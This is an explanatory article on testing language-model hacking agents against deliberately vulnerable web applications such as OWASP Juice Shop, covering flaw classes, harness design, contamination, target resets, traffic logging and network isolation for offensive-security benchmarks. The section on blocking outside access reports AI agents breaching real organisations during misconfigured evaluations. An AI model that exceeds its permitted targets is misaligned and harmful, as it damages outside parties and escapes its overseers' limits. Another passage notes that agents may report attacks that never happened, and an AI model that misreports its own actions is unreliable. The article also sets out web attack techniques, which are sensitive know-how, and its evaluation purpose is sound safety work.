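# Measuring the hacking ability of language models with deliberately vulnerable web applications such as OWASP Juice Shop

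## What deliberately vulnerable web applications are and why AI agents are tested on them

A deliberately vulnerable web application is built with known security flaws so that people or programs can practise attacking it without harming anyone. Security teachers have used such applications for many years, and the makers of security scanners test their products on them to see which flaws the products miss. Since 2023, researchers have also been testing language models on them. A model that can send web requests and read the replies can try to break into the application much as a student would, and the number of flaws it exploits is a rough measure of how well it can hack.

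The best-known example is OWASP Juice Shop, an imitation online shop that volunteers maintain under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. It is free, runs on a laptop, and records which flaws a visitor has exploited. It is less clear whether a score on it measures skill at attacking software, or whether that score can be compared with one from a different test. Both answers depend on how web applications work and how evaluators run the tests.

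### How a web application works

The browser runs on the visitor's machine and displays the pages. The server is a program run by the operator that answers the browser's requests, and its database stores lasting data such as accounts, prices, orders and the contents of shopping baskets. When a customer opens her basket, the browser sends a request, a short message containing the address of the item to fetch and any accompanying data. The server looks up the basket in the database and sends back a response. Older applications returned a finished page each time. In newer ones, including Juice Shop, the browser loads a single page with JavaScript code that fetches data piece by piece from a set of addresses on the server, called the application programming interface (API).

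Each request is independent of the others, so the server needs a way to recognize a user who has already logged in. The usual solution is a login token, a string that the server issues when the user enters the correct password and that the browser sends with every later request.

The visitor controls everything the browser sends to the server. The page may offer only a button, but the visitor can write the request by hand, change a number in it or leave out a field. Many flaws arise because a programmer forgot this when writing the server code. Four classes of flaw appear very often in tests of AI agents.

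SQL injection is an attack on an application's database. Database queries are written in SQL, and a careless programmer may build one by pasting a visitor's input directly into its text. Input containing SQL can then change the query, making the database return or alter data the programmer never meant to expose. One Juice Shop task is to retrieve a list of all user credentials using SQL injection.

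Cross-site scripting targets other visitors to the application. The application puts text that one person submitted, such as a product review, into a page without first making it harmless. If the text contains script code, other visitors' browsers run it as part of the application's own page, and it can act through their logged-in accounts.

Broken access control means that the server does not check whether the sender of a request is allowed to access what they requested. For example, a customer might change the basket number in a request and get a stranger's basket. Exploiting this kind of flaw takes no special syntax. The security training company SANS reports that the draft 2025 edition of OWASP's Top Ten, a list of the most serious risks to web applications, keeps broken access control in first place and puts injection in fifth. OWASP's *Vulnerability Categories* puts cross-site scripting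 under the same Top Ten entry as injection.

Many login tokens contain the user's identity in readable form, followed by a digital signature that the server should verify. If the server accepts a token with no signature, or verifies the signature wrongly, an attacker can forge a token and pose as someone else. Juice Shop has a task for each of these mistakes, and the one that requires an almost properly signed forgery has the highest difficulty rating.

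### Penetration tests and capture-the-flag exercises

In a penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it, before a hostile attacker does the same. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the phases as reconnaissance (finding out what is there), vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation (turning limited access into fuller control), lateral movement to other machines, and reporting. Each phase takes expertise, so the work is expensive and hard to repeat every time the software changes. The cost is the main commercial reason for automating it.

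Capture-the-flag exercises are used for security training. The player has to exploit one or more vulnerabilities to obtain a flag, a secret string that proves the break-in. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) distinguishes two formats. "Jeopardy" events offer separate tasks sorted by topic, while in attack-and-defence events each team protects its own systems and attacks those of the other teams. Jeopardy tasks are easier to score but less realistic. Besides break-ins, they also cover cryptography, hidden messages in images and logic puzzles.

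The makers of a deliberately vulnerable web application plant its flaws and know what they are, as the organisers of a capture-the-flag exercise do. Evaluators need this knowledge to compute a success rate (the share of tasks or attempts that succeed). In a penetration test, nobody knows in advance how many flaws exist, so a tester who finds none may have tested a secure system or missed every flaw.

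### OWASP Juice Shop

Björn Kimminich began writing Juice Shop in September 2014. According to OWASP's *Why the Juice Shop exists*, his employer needed a new security training environment because the old one was built when servers assembled every page and no longer resembled current web software. OWASP accepted the project in September 2016 and had promoted it to "flagship", its top maturity level, by the end of July 2018. Kimminich still leads it, now with Jannik Hollenbach, and OWASP counts 173 contributors. The name is a literal translation of *Saftladen*, a German word for a business that sells lousy goods and treats its customers badly.

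A visitor to Juice Shop sees a small online fruit juice store with accounts, product reviews, baskets and discount coupons. Everything works except payment and delivery. Kimminich wanted it to look like a realistic shop because many of the practice applications available in 2014 contained little besides their security flaws.

Juice Shop turns its flaws into challenges, which are tasks that the software marks as solved when it detects the right effect. OWASP's *Challenge tracking* explains that each challenge has a difficulty rating of one to six stars, and that the maintainers have adjusted the ratings over the years in response to users. The ratings therefore reflect what people find hard, which may differ from what a language model finds hard. A score board lists the challenges with short descriptions. Some are almost instructions, while others only hint at the task. The score board is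 hidden, and finding it is one of the easy challenges. A notification appears as soon as a visitor solves a challenge. Most challenges offer several hints that visitors can unlock, and some come with a scripted tutorial. Evaluators of AI agents have since used the score board to measure agents' performance, although it was not designed for that purpose.

The number of challenges depends on the edition. *Why the Juice Shop exists* still gives 102, and Kimminich spoke of 106 on The Application Security Podcast around 2023. In May 2026, the demonstration copy that OWASP keeps online listed 112. According to the release notes, version 19.2.0 (OWASP, 2026) added one hacking challenge in March. Version 20.0.0 (OWASP, 2026) followed in May, adding three about a chatbot that runs on a language model and removing two about an older chatbot. These changes imply that the editions just before March 2026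 had 110 challenges, a figure that still appears in comparisons of AI agents. The project has since reached version 20.2.0, so 112 may be out of date.

The solutions to all of Juice Shop's challenges are public. Kimminich's free companion guide, *Pwning OWASP Juice Shop*, covers each class of flaw in its own chapter, and its appendix contains what OWASP describes as complete step-by-step solutions to every challenge. These solutions, a last resort for students, are a likely source of contamination when language models are tested, meaning that they may have been in the model's training data.

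Other practice targets in the same literature include DVWA (Damn Vulnerable Web Application), a smaller application that lets the user set the difficulty, and WebGoat, also from OWASP, which presents its flaws as guided lessons. Metasploitable 2 is a whole virtual computer full of outdated services, only some of which are web applications. *SYNAPSE* (2026), a paper on an AI tutor for secure programming, groups Juice Shop with DVWA as stand-alone environments where the learner must first discover that a weakness exists. This makes them more interesting tests of an agent than exercises that point to the faulty line.

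### How an agent attacks a target

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, which is the program around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules. The model and the harness together make an agent.

Suppose the task is to view another customer's basket. The harness gives the model a prompt with the target's address, the goal and a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, perhaps to request the shop's front page. The harness runs it and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. The model sees from the output that the shop has a registration form and writes a command to create an account. A few rounds later, it has logged in and opened its own basket, and the recorded traffic shows that the request contained a basket number. The model repeats the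 request with a different number. If the server returns another customer's basket, Juice Shop marks the challenge solved. Otherwise, the model sees that the server refused the request and tries something else.

The agent repeats this cycle of command and observation until it succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget of steps, time or money for the run. He et al. single out tool use, feedback from the environment and persistent memory as the parts that turn a model into this kind of agent. Feedback matters a great deal because a model that has to write a whole attack in advance must guess how the target will respond, whereas an agent can make a bad guess, read the error message and correct itself.

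The quality of the harness also affects the result, or at least the cost of getting it. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) compared custom agents of increasing complexity on 30 web challenges that had no published solutions. The best of them solved 19, as did Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, but the custom agent needed fewer steps and less money.

### From teaching people to testing language models

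Juice Shop was also used to test automatic scanners before language models arrived. OWASP invites scanner makers to try their tools on it because its pages are built with JavaScript, which makes them hard for an automatic tool to explore. The developers of ZAP, an open-source scanner, use it to check whether their crawler finds all the pages it should, and they publish a score of 91% for the addresses found. This score measures only exploration, and a scanner can still miss a flaw on a page it finds.

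Research on hacking with language models began with two papers in the summer of 2023, which every other paper in Happe and Cito's review cites. In July, *Getting pwn'd by AI* connected a model to a practice machine in a closed loop, and the model tried to gain administrator rights without help. In PentestGPT, published in August, the model proposed the steps, and a person typed the commands and reported the results. Both used existing teaching material as targets, as did PenHeal, a 2024 system tested on Metasploitable 2. In February 2024, Fang and colleagues tested autonomous attacks on websites, using 15 tasks they had made themselves. The review covers 18 testbeds, each consisting of one or more targets and the network, reset procedure and logging around them. Seven of the testbeds reused existing capture-the-flag tasks, which Happe and Cito say helps reproducibility because other researchers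 can usually obtain the same tasks.

The field has grown quickly since. In a collection of 81 papers, He and colleagues found 2 from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026, which leaves 13 for 2024. By February 2025, a working group at OWASP (2025) had set GPT-4o and Claude five hacking tasks on Juice Shop. The DeepSeek models that the group ran locally failed the preliminary tasks.

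Web applications suit this research partly because researchers can attack a copy on their own machine without harming anyone or breaking the law. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* adds that web applications account for nearly 44% of security incidents. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) adds that models were still relatively weak at web attacks, so the tasks separated good systems from poor ones. That advantage will not last, because a set of tasks can no longer rank strong models once they all solve it. The study also avoided well-known material, whose answers models might have memorised, and used 22 original challenges from XBOW, a company that develops automated penetration testing.

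Academic researchers use the results to compare models and harnesses. Safety teams at AI companies test a model's hacking ability before release to decide which safeguards it needs, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests to track what current models can do. Vendors of automated penetration testing use the scores to improve and advertise their products. Their customers want to know how many real flaws a product will find for the money, while safety teams want to know what a model would let malicious users do that they could not do before.

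### Honeypots and the two kinds of validity

A honeypot is a decoy system that its operator monitors to record attackers' behaviour. Like Juice Shop, it has no real customers to harm, but it is useful only while attackers believe it is a real system, whereas visitors to Juice Shop know it is a practice target. Researchers use honeypots to watch for AI agents on the open internet, and also place decoys inside tests to see how an agent responds.

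In psychology and test design, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, which here is the ability to attack software. Juice Shop has small problems with construct validity. OWASP's *Challenge hunting* lists challenges that involve forged tokens and stolen credentials, but also one that asks the visitor to close several "challenge solved" notifications at once. That challenge takes no attacking skill, yet it counts as one solved challenge, the same as forging a token.

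The way researchers define success can distort a result more than an odd task can. *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) reports 82.0% success over 12 runs in Juice Shop scenarios, where several models voted on each action. According to the paper, its software recognised the patterns of injection and scripting attacks and logged them as successful probes, while blocking unsafe execution outside controlled environments. The 82% should therefore not be compared with a share of Juice Shop's challenges solved, because it is much easier to produce an attempt that looks like an attack than an attack that works.

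External validity is how well a test result predicts behaviour on systems outside the test. An agent might show real skill on Juice Shop and still do poorly against a company's live shop, which has no list of challenges and no guarantee that a flaw exists. The company may also have a security team that notices strange requests early and blocks the sender.

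## Choosing the target and preparing it for a test

The choice of target limits what the score can mean. The usual options are one application with many flaws, a suite of small targets with one flaw each, real software with publicly known flaws, and a host that runs several vulnerable services. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers and found little agreement even on test size. The testbeds contained 1 to 200 tasks, with a median of 15. In a test with 15 tasks, one extra success raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

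Researchers also disagree about what belongs in a test, because nobody maintains an authoritative list of hacking techniques to draw tasks from. Many start from broad lists such as the OWASP Top Ten, where the entry "injection" covers dozens of techniques. They can then say that a testbed with one injection task covers that entry, even though it omits nearly all of those techniques. The papers in the review typically assigned their tasks to such categories, but none showed how much of the field the tasks covered. Two of the testbeds included basic operations, such as reading and writing files, which an agent needs during an attack but which are not attacks themselves.

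### One application with many flaws

A large application such as Juice Shop can test the range of an agent's skills. It also tests whether the agent can explore a working shop to find where each flaw might be, which a single-page exercise cannot do.

The number of solved challenges is a poor count of separate skills because some challenges depend on others. OWASP tags some as prerequisites, which a visitor realistically has to solve before certain others. An agent that misses a prerequisite may fail several later challenges for the same reason, and one discovery can lead to several successes.

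Happe and Cito had a different problem with lin.security, the practice machine they used for *Getting pwn'd by AI*. It offers several ways to gain administrator rights, and the models always exploited the same simple ones, so a successful run gave no information about the harder flaws. In a later study they switched to a set of 12 tasks, with one virtual machine for each class of vulnerability. This is less of a problem with Juice Shop because it registers each challenge separately, and an evaluator can ask for a particular one. But an agent told only to break into the shop can still take the easiest way in and stop.

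Coverage figures, which measure the share of a target's flaws an agent found, are another weak point because the documentation of training machines is often incomplete. PenHeal's developers listed the classes of attack that Metasploitable 2 included, but public walkthroughs of the machine contain others. Happe and Cito think this invalidates the coverage figures. They had the same difficulty with GOAD, a practice network of five Windows servers and 30 user accounts. It has dozens of possible attack paths but no complete list of them, so they could count the accounts and machines an agent took over but not estimate what share of the flaws it had found.

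Juice Shop's maintainers document it well, but an agent may exploit a weakness that none of the 112 listed challenges covers. A score on Juice Shop is therefore best stated as a share of the challenges, not of the shop's flaws.

### One flaw per container

With a suite of small targets, the evaluator can see which classes of flaw an agent can exploit. For example, an agent might solve the injection tasks but fail the access control tasks, a difference that a total score for a large application might hide. Each task also starts in a clean state, and a failure on one doesn't affect the next. AutoPenBench, one of the testbeds in the review, has 33 containerized tasks with one vulnerability each.

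The agent's task is much easier because it can assume that every target has a flaw and, usually, that exploiting one flaw is enough. In a company's network, an attacker may have to take over a user's account and then use it for a sensitive operation. Test designers often split such a chain into separate tasks because single steps are easier to score and repeat. Happe and Cito object that the resulting test cannot show whether a model can plan an attack from beginning to end. The suite also does not measure how an agent behaves when there is nothing to find, unless the evaluator adds targets without flaws.

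### Known flaws in real software

Evaluators can also install an outdated version of a real program that has a published flaw. Most such flaws have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which another laboratory can use to find and install the same version. Unlike a deliberately vulnerable application, the program has the size and untidy code of software built for actual use, and its flaw was not designed for teaching.

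In 2024, Fang and colleagues built two testbeds of 15 tasks each in this way and dismissed existing testbeds as "toy problems". Happe and Cito point out that Fang and colleagues never defined the term, and that two of the best-known capture-the-flag collections, Cybench and the NYU CTF dataset, are themselves partly based on CVEs. So the origin of a flaw is a weak guide to how realistic or difficult a task is.

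The result depends heavily on how much the evaluator tells the agent about the flaw. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, cites Fang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 succeeded on 87% of a set of published flaws when it received the CVE description, but on only 7% without it. Those figures are old and are a poor guide to current models. They still show that evaluators can use the same targets to test whether an agent can turn a known weakness into a working attack or, if they withhold the description, whether it can also discover the weakness itself.

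Published flaws also carry a risk of contamination, because their explanations are public too. Several research groups therefore chose only flaws published after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. This assumes that nobody discussed or exploited the flaw before its publication. According to Happe and Cito, that assumption fails by definition for flaws that attackers were already using before a fix existed. The rule also excludes older techniques, even though company networks often still run old software. The set may also become unsuitable for newer models, because training data with a later cut-off may include explanations of every flaw in it.

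### Several services on one host

Real servers often run more than one program, and an attacker has to decide where to begin. Erdem built a small version of this situation on a rented virtual machine running Juice Shop, a remote-login service with a weak password, and a file server that was open to anyone and held a file of login credentials. Two of the four models attacked the file server first in most runs, GPT-4o-mini in 82% and a small Qwen model in 63%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began with the web services.

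The arrangement also let Erdem see whether an agent used information from one service against another. The Qwen model tried the file server's credentials on the remote-login service in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while the other two models never did. Erdem accepts that the design cannot separate the models' ability from the test conditions, because the harness kept the full conversation for Qwen but only the recent part for the commercial models, and GPT-4o-mini went through more rounds than the others. The test also used only one of Juice Shop's flaws, an SQL injection in the product search, so it covered little of the range that makes the shop useful.

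*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) placed 40 web challenges from capture-the-flag events and training platforms on one virtual machine, each in its own container. The agents had to discover the services, choose which to attack and decide when to give up on one. Of the six models tested, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags. GPT 5.2 submitted 7 flags, all correct. The benchmark recorded both as having worked through all 40 services, so neither missed flags merely because it never reached most of the targets.

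Results like these are hard to interpret, since an agent may miss a flag because it could not exploit the flaw or because it gave up on a promising service too early. An evaluator could distinguish these causes by also testing the same agent on each service alone, with the same budget for that service. The 40 challenges were written independently of each other, so the host offers fewer natural chances than Erdem's does to use a discovery from one service on another.

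Most tests of web hacking are probably best run on two targets, a suite with one flaw per container and a large application such as Juice Shop. If an agent exploits a class of flaw in the suite but misses it in Juice Shop, it can probably carry out the attack but failed to find where to use it. If it fails on both, it may lack the technique. Known flaws in real software are worth the extra preparation if the test is about real software, and a host running several services is worth it if the test is about how an agent divides its effort.

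### Containers, virtual machines and cloud platforms

Other researchers can check a result only if they can rebuild the target. All the testbeds in Happe and Cito's review ran in containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Containers use fewer resources and are quick to replace, which suits web applications. However, they effectively rule out Windows targets and cannot safely hold kernel flaws, because an attack on one would reach the host. Happe and Cito recommend virtual machines for any test that includes attacks on the operating system.

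Researchers can keep a copy of an application such as Juice Shop, but not of the practice machines that commercial training platforms such as Hack The Box and TryHackMe run in the cloud. The operators do not guarantee that software versions will stay the same, and they typically do not publish instructions for building the machines. Hack The Box also reserves its retired machines for paying customers. A researcher who repeats a test a year later may be attacking a different target under the same name, or may find that the target is no longer available.

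Building a new testbed does not solve the problem unless its makers release it. Of the six testbeds that researchers had built themselves, Happe and Cito found only one that was public. Two others were reproducible because their makers had listed the CVEs. For the remaining three, the makers gave little more than the classes of attack, which is not enough to rebuild them. Happe and Cito recommend making every testbed, or at least the instructions for building it, available offline.

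### Fixing the version

OWASP's volunteers change Juice Shop several times a year, so an evaluator has to specify the exact version to test. OWASP's ordinary installation instructions fetch the latest stable release, which may be different next month. Docker, the software most people use to run containers, starts each one from an image, a packaged copy of the application. OWASP labels its images with version numbers, and an evaluator can request a specific one. However, a publisher can attach an existing version label to a new image, so it is stricter to request an image by its digest, a long code computed from the image's contents that changes if they do.

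Small differences between versions of Juice Shop can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In one challenge, the visitor must get around a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by submitting at least ten pieces of customer feedback within a time limit. The limit is 10 seconds in OWASP's guide for version 20.0.0, but it was 20 seconds on OWASP's online demonstration copy in May 2026. Either figure may have been out of date, and the only way to find the limit for a given test is to read the task on the copy that the agent will attack.

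The new chatbot in version 20 of Juice Shop needs a language model, which OWASP does not include in the package. By default, Juice Shop looks for a model on the same machine. OWASP recommends a small one, qwen3.5:9b, but an evaluator can connect almost any other. Some challenges require the visitor to persuade the chatbot to give out a discount coupon, and some models may be much easier to persuade than others. Two laboratories can use the same image and still set tasks of different difficulty, so the chatbot's model and settings belong in the record with the image's digest.

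### Recording which challenges are available

Some of Juice Shop's flaws endanger the computer that runs it, for example by letting an attacker execute commands on the server or overwrite its files. According to OWASP's page on challenge tracking, the software disables these flaws and the challenges based on them when it detects that it is running in a container. Most evaluators run it that way, so their agents may face fewer than 112 challenges.

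The challenges disabled in a container include both of those on XML external entities, a flaw in which the server reads files that an attacker's document refers to. OWASP's *XML External Entities (XXE)* explains that aggressive attacks on the component that reads the documents crashed the whole server. OWASP also lists the challenges on template injection and insecure deserialization, which can let an attacker run code on the server, as well as two on database injection and one on overwriting a file, for a total of at least eight. If a container disables eight of 112 challenges, an agent that solves all the others scores only 93% of the full list.

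Testers have to get the exact number from the running copy. OWASP's *Customization* describes a slightly different rule, in which the default setting disables the dangerous challenges if the software detects what appears to be a production environment, meaning one likely to receive internet traffic. The number can also differ between hosting services. OWASP's demonstration copy runs on the cloud service Heroku, and 12 of its first 84 challenges were marked as potentially harmful there. Six of those were cross-site scripting challenges, which put other visitors at risk on a public site but pose little risk on a closed test network.

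An evaluator can turn off the safety mode to make the dangerous challenges available again. This tests the agent more fully but could also let it run commands on the server, so running the application in a container inside a virtual machine is a sensible precaution. Whether the mode is on or off, the evaluator needs to publish the setting and the number of challenges that were available, because otherwise readers can't tell whether two scores of 60% refer to the same set of challenges.

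### Deciding what the agent can see

Juice Shop has a score board, hints and success notifications that a real online shop would not have, so an evaluator has to decide how much of this help to keep. An agent that can't see the notifications has to judge for itself whether an attack worked and when to stop working on a flaw.

OWASP provides settings that hide Juice Shop's hints, notifications and tutorials, and others that remove the version number and the link to the project's source code from the pages. Evaluators can also give the shop a new name, logo and range of products. A model may still recognise Juice Shop from the way it is built, but it will not be able to identify the application from the page title and recall published solutions that way.

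An agent can send requests directly to the server, so hiding something on the page is not always enough. OWASP's *Integration* documents an address where a running copy of Juice Shop lists every challenge, with its description and whether it has been solved. Another address returns the vulnerable source code for many of the challenges. OWASP intended these addresses for teachers who want to connect Juice Shop to their own systems. Before the test, the evaluator should request both addresses from the agent's position and either block them or report that they were open.

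Giving the agent the source code is legitimate if the evaluator does so deliberately. Companies often give testers their code to save time. An agent with the code can look for the programmer's mistake directly, while an agent without it has to infer the mistake from the server's responses. These are different skills, so scores obtained with and without the code should be reported separately.

### Resetting the target between runs

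Attacks can change the application's data. One Juice Shop challenge is to delete all the five-star feedback, and another is to change a particular user's password. If the next agent attacks the same copy, the feedback is already gone and the old password no longer works. A challenge may also appear as solved before the agent has sent any requests.

Restarting Juice Shop removes most of these traces, because each time the software starts, it wipes its database and the folder that visitors may have changed. Kimminich's guide describes this as a repair mechanism, since aggressive automatic tools can crash the server. But if an agent crashes the shop in the middle of a run, the restart also deletes the record of what the agent had solved, so the evaluator should save each success outside the target as it happens. OWASP supports this with a webhook, an automatic message that the shop sends to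 a chosen address whenever someone solves a challenge.

Juice Shop's score board can show solved challenges after a restart, because the application stores a visitor's progress in a browser cookie for up to 30 days and restores it when the visitor returns. On the demonstration copy of May 2026, 12 of the first 84 challenges were marked solved less than four seconds after the database was created. That is too fast for a person, so the application had probably restored earlier progress. An agent that starts with another agent's browser profile could likewise get credit for that agent's work.

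The safe procedure is to delete the container after each run, create a new one from the same image and give the agent a new session, with no cookies, login tokens or files from earlier runs. The database should also start with the same data each time (reseeding). In a customised shop, this means setting every product's price in the configuration file, because Juice Shop assigns a random price to any product without one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *ATOBench*, using a copy of version 20.1.1 fixed by its digest, and checked before every run that the target behaved as expected. Erdem deployed a fresh machine for each batch of runs, which takes less time, but an early run may have affected a later one in the same batch.

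Each run also needs its own copy of the application. OWASP designed Juice Shop for one user per copy, and if two agents attack the same copy at once, their progress appears on the same score board.

### Recording the traffic

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did, because a language model can describe an attack that never took place. Evaluators can get a more reliable record by placing a proxy, a program that forwards and saves every request and reply, between the agent and the target. If the agent is given only the proxy's address and has no other network route to the target, all its traffic with the target is recorded. Evaluators can then check the log to see which request made an attack succeed and whether the agent found the list of challenges or the source code.

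The evaluator's own monitoring tools can also affect the score. One Juice Shop challenge is to find the page where the server publishes its usage statistics, and Juice Shop marks it as solved when it receives a request for that page. Monitoring programs request such pages automatically. OWASP has added a list of common monitoring programs to ignore, but a program not on the list could solve the challenge without the evaluator noticing. The evaluator can check for this by running Juice Shop for a trial period with all the monitoring switched on and no agent present.

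### Blocking outside access

An agent in a hacking test has been told to break into systems, so it must not be able to reach any system except its target. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on a separate case in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during such an evaluation. The network must enforce the limit, because telling the agent to stay within the test is not enough. Before the first run, evaluators need to check from inside the agent's environment that it can reach only the target.

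Agents normally need to connect to the company that runs the language model. The harness usually contacts the model from outside the closed network and runs the model's commands inside it. The shop's chatbot can use a model on a local machine so that the network can stay closed.

Blocking internet access makes some Juice Shop challenges unsolvable or changes what they measure. Two challenges involving a cryptocurrency wallet depend on an outside service and a personal access key. Others require internet research, such as looking for a leaked password or for facts about a fictional customer's life that answer a security question. OWASP tags these "OSINT", short for open-source intelligence, and ten of the first 84 challenges on the demonstration copy had this tag. An agent without internet access may still solve some of them by guessing or because its model remembers the answer from training,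 but this is little evidence of its ability to do the research. Evaluators who block the internet should exclude challenges that depend on it from the total before the first run, so that the results can't influence which ones are removed.

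## Setting the agent's tools, instructions and budget

The same model can solve a challenge in one harness and fail it in another, depending on whether the model can run scripts, how much information the prompt contains and how soon the harness stops the run. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and comparing two models means little if they ran in different harnesses.

### Tools

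An agent whose only tool sends web requests has to write every request and read every reply itself. If it also has a shell, or command line, it can write a script that tries a hundred basket numbers in one step and prints only those that worked. A browser matters most for cross-site scripting, where the attack succeeds only if the injected script runs in a page.

Scanners have attack knowledge built in. Erdem prompted the models to use sqlmap, which finds and exploits SQL injection automatically, and the Juice Shop flaw counted as exploited when sqlmap reported it. A model could therefore succeed by choosing the right program and giving it the right address, without knowing how to write an injection.

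By contrast, *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) used a minimal setup. For the security company TrustedSec, McGrath tested six models on a local server and gave them only two tools for attacking Juice Shop. One sent a web request, and the other converted text into the encodings that web addresses and login tokens use. The system prompt was a single sentence telling the model it was a penetration tester. Each model had 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, with a limit of 5 to 10 turns per attempt, for a total of 4,800 runs.

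Google's gemma4:31b passed 98.5% of its runs, and even the weakest model, qwen3:32b, passed 85.4%. The largest model, Nvidia's nemotron-3-super, came only fourth. Most models almost always completed the basic login bypass, forged an unsigned login token and downloaded an exposed file.

The models differed more on the harder tasks. gemma4 and qwen3.5:27b obtained a restricted file in every run, but qwen3:32b did so in 58% of runs and qwen3-coder in 37%. That task depends on one particular trick, which a model is unlikely to discover by trial and error in ten turns. qwen3-coder also viewed another customer's basket in only 57% of runs. It could describe the attack correctly but kept requesting its own basket. nemotron and Mistral's devstral-small-2 had the most trouble registering an account with administrator rights, succeeding in 66% and 69% of runs.

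These figures need care because they cover only eight of the 30 planned challenges. McGrath dropped several because the tools could not carry out the attack. One required a file upload in a format that the request tool could not produce, so the server rejected all 100 attempts even though the models had written suitable attack documents. Another required a cryptographic signature that neither tool could compute. McGrath also dropped cross-site scripting because the harness had no browser to show whether a script had run.

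A second challenge has the same signature problem. The task is to crack a weak signing key, but Juice Shop's tokens do not have one. The models still passed 98.5% of these runs, nearly always by logging in through SQL injection and reusing the valid administrator token they received. McGrath acknowledges this and keeps the challenge as a test of chaining steps. Leaving it out would lower the average success rate from 92.6% to 91.7%.

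Removing three challenges on extracting data through SQL injection matters more. qwen3.5 had attempted them 256 times without success, and counting those runs would cut its success rate from 97.5% to about 74%. McGrath concludes that the models have knowledge of some attacks that they cannot carry out because these take many dependent steps. That may be true, but any model would have little chance of extracting data one character at a time with so few turns and no way to run a script. McGrath adds that Claude Code, which could write and run Python scripts, solved the challenges in less than ten minutes. It had both a stronger model and better tools, so we cannot tell which made the difference.

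An agent with internet search may find a published Juice Shop solution, and the test then measures its ability to search and follow instructions. Real attackers can search too, so allowing search is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what an agent could do in practice, but scores with and without search belong in separate columns. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which ranks models by their ability to find and patch bugs in open-source programs, moved its tasks offline in version 1.1. Vals AI tightened its grading at the same time and warns readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

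### Guidance

The simplest prompt gives the agent only the target's address and an instruction to attack, so the agent has to work out what the application does and where it might be weak. The agent can skip most of that search if the prompt also gives a goal and names an endpoint (the address of one particular function on the server). If the prompt gives step-by-step instructions, the agent only has to carry them out.

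McGrath's prompts were of the last two kinds. Some gave an endpoint and a goal, and others spelled out the steps, but the models always had to write the attack itself. These prompts are a good test of whether a model can confirm a suspected flaw, but not of how many of Juice Shop's 112 challenges it would solve if it started at the front page. The amount of guidance and the difficulty both varied from challenge to challenge, so we can't tell from the results how much the guidance helped.

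The security researcher Tarun Koyalwar tested models on 54 web applications with a minimal prompt and no source code or description of how the applications worked. Underhill (2026) reports in *BSides 2026* that many models named the right flaw and the right technique but then failed because of a small error, such as a malformed request or a message to the wrong host. Koyalwar uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model can do and what it does in a given run. A harness that checks the format of requests might close part of this gap without changing the model.

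Some harnesses also give guidance during the run. When a model in McGrath's test replied with an explanation, the harness prompted it to send a request instead. Erdem's harness prompted models that kept repeating themselves to move on to the next phase of the attack. Such reminders can keep a run from stalling, so readers need to see them as well as the opening prompt.

### What a specialised harness adds

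Many research groups build harnesses for penetration testing, with several cooperating agents, a planner or a store of attack knowledge, and report a high score as evidence that the design works. But a newer harness often runs a newer model too. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, an evaluator needs to know how the same model scores in an ordinary harness.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) measured this in *Baselines Before Architecture* using the XBOW suite, a set of 104 small web applications that the company XBOW released publicly for testing. Each application runs in its own container and hides a flag. The tasks cover 26 categories of vulnerability, and a task can belong to more than one. Coverage is uneven, with cross-site scripting in 23 tasks, default passwords in 18, access to other users' records in 15 and SQL injection in only 6. The suite has become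 a common benchmark because success is easy to check and several groups have published scores on it. It is limited by having only one target per container, and the targets do not defend themselves.

Dhakal and colleagues ran three general-purpose coding agents on the whole suite, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode and Pi. None is specially equipped for hacking. All three used GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per task, and each went through the suite twice. The researchers then tested Codex with two security-specific prompts and, in its default setup, with two newer models.

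| Agent and model | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Codex, GPT-5, security prompt for the whole system | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | $50.49 |
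| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | $69.53 |

Even among agents with no security features, the choice of harness changed the number of tasks solved in the first pass by 12 or 13. OpenCode and Pi cost less than half as much as Codex, partly because they stopped earlier on many of the tasks they failed. Dhakal and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models, which may also have given Codex an advantage because OpenAI designed it around its own models.

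With either security prompt, the agent cost more to run and solved fewer tasks in each pass than with the default, though one prompt came within two tasks of the default in its second pass. With only two passes per prompt, this is good evidence that the added text didn't help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

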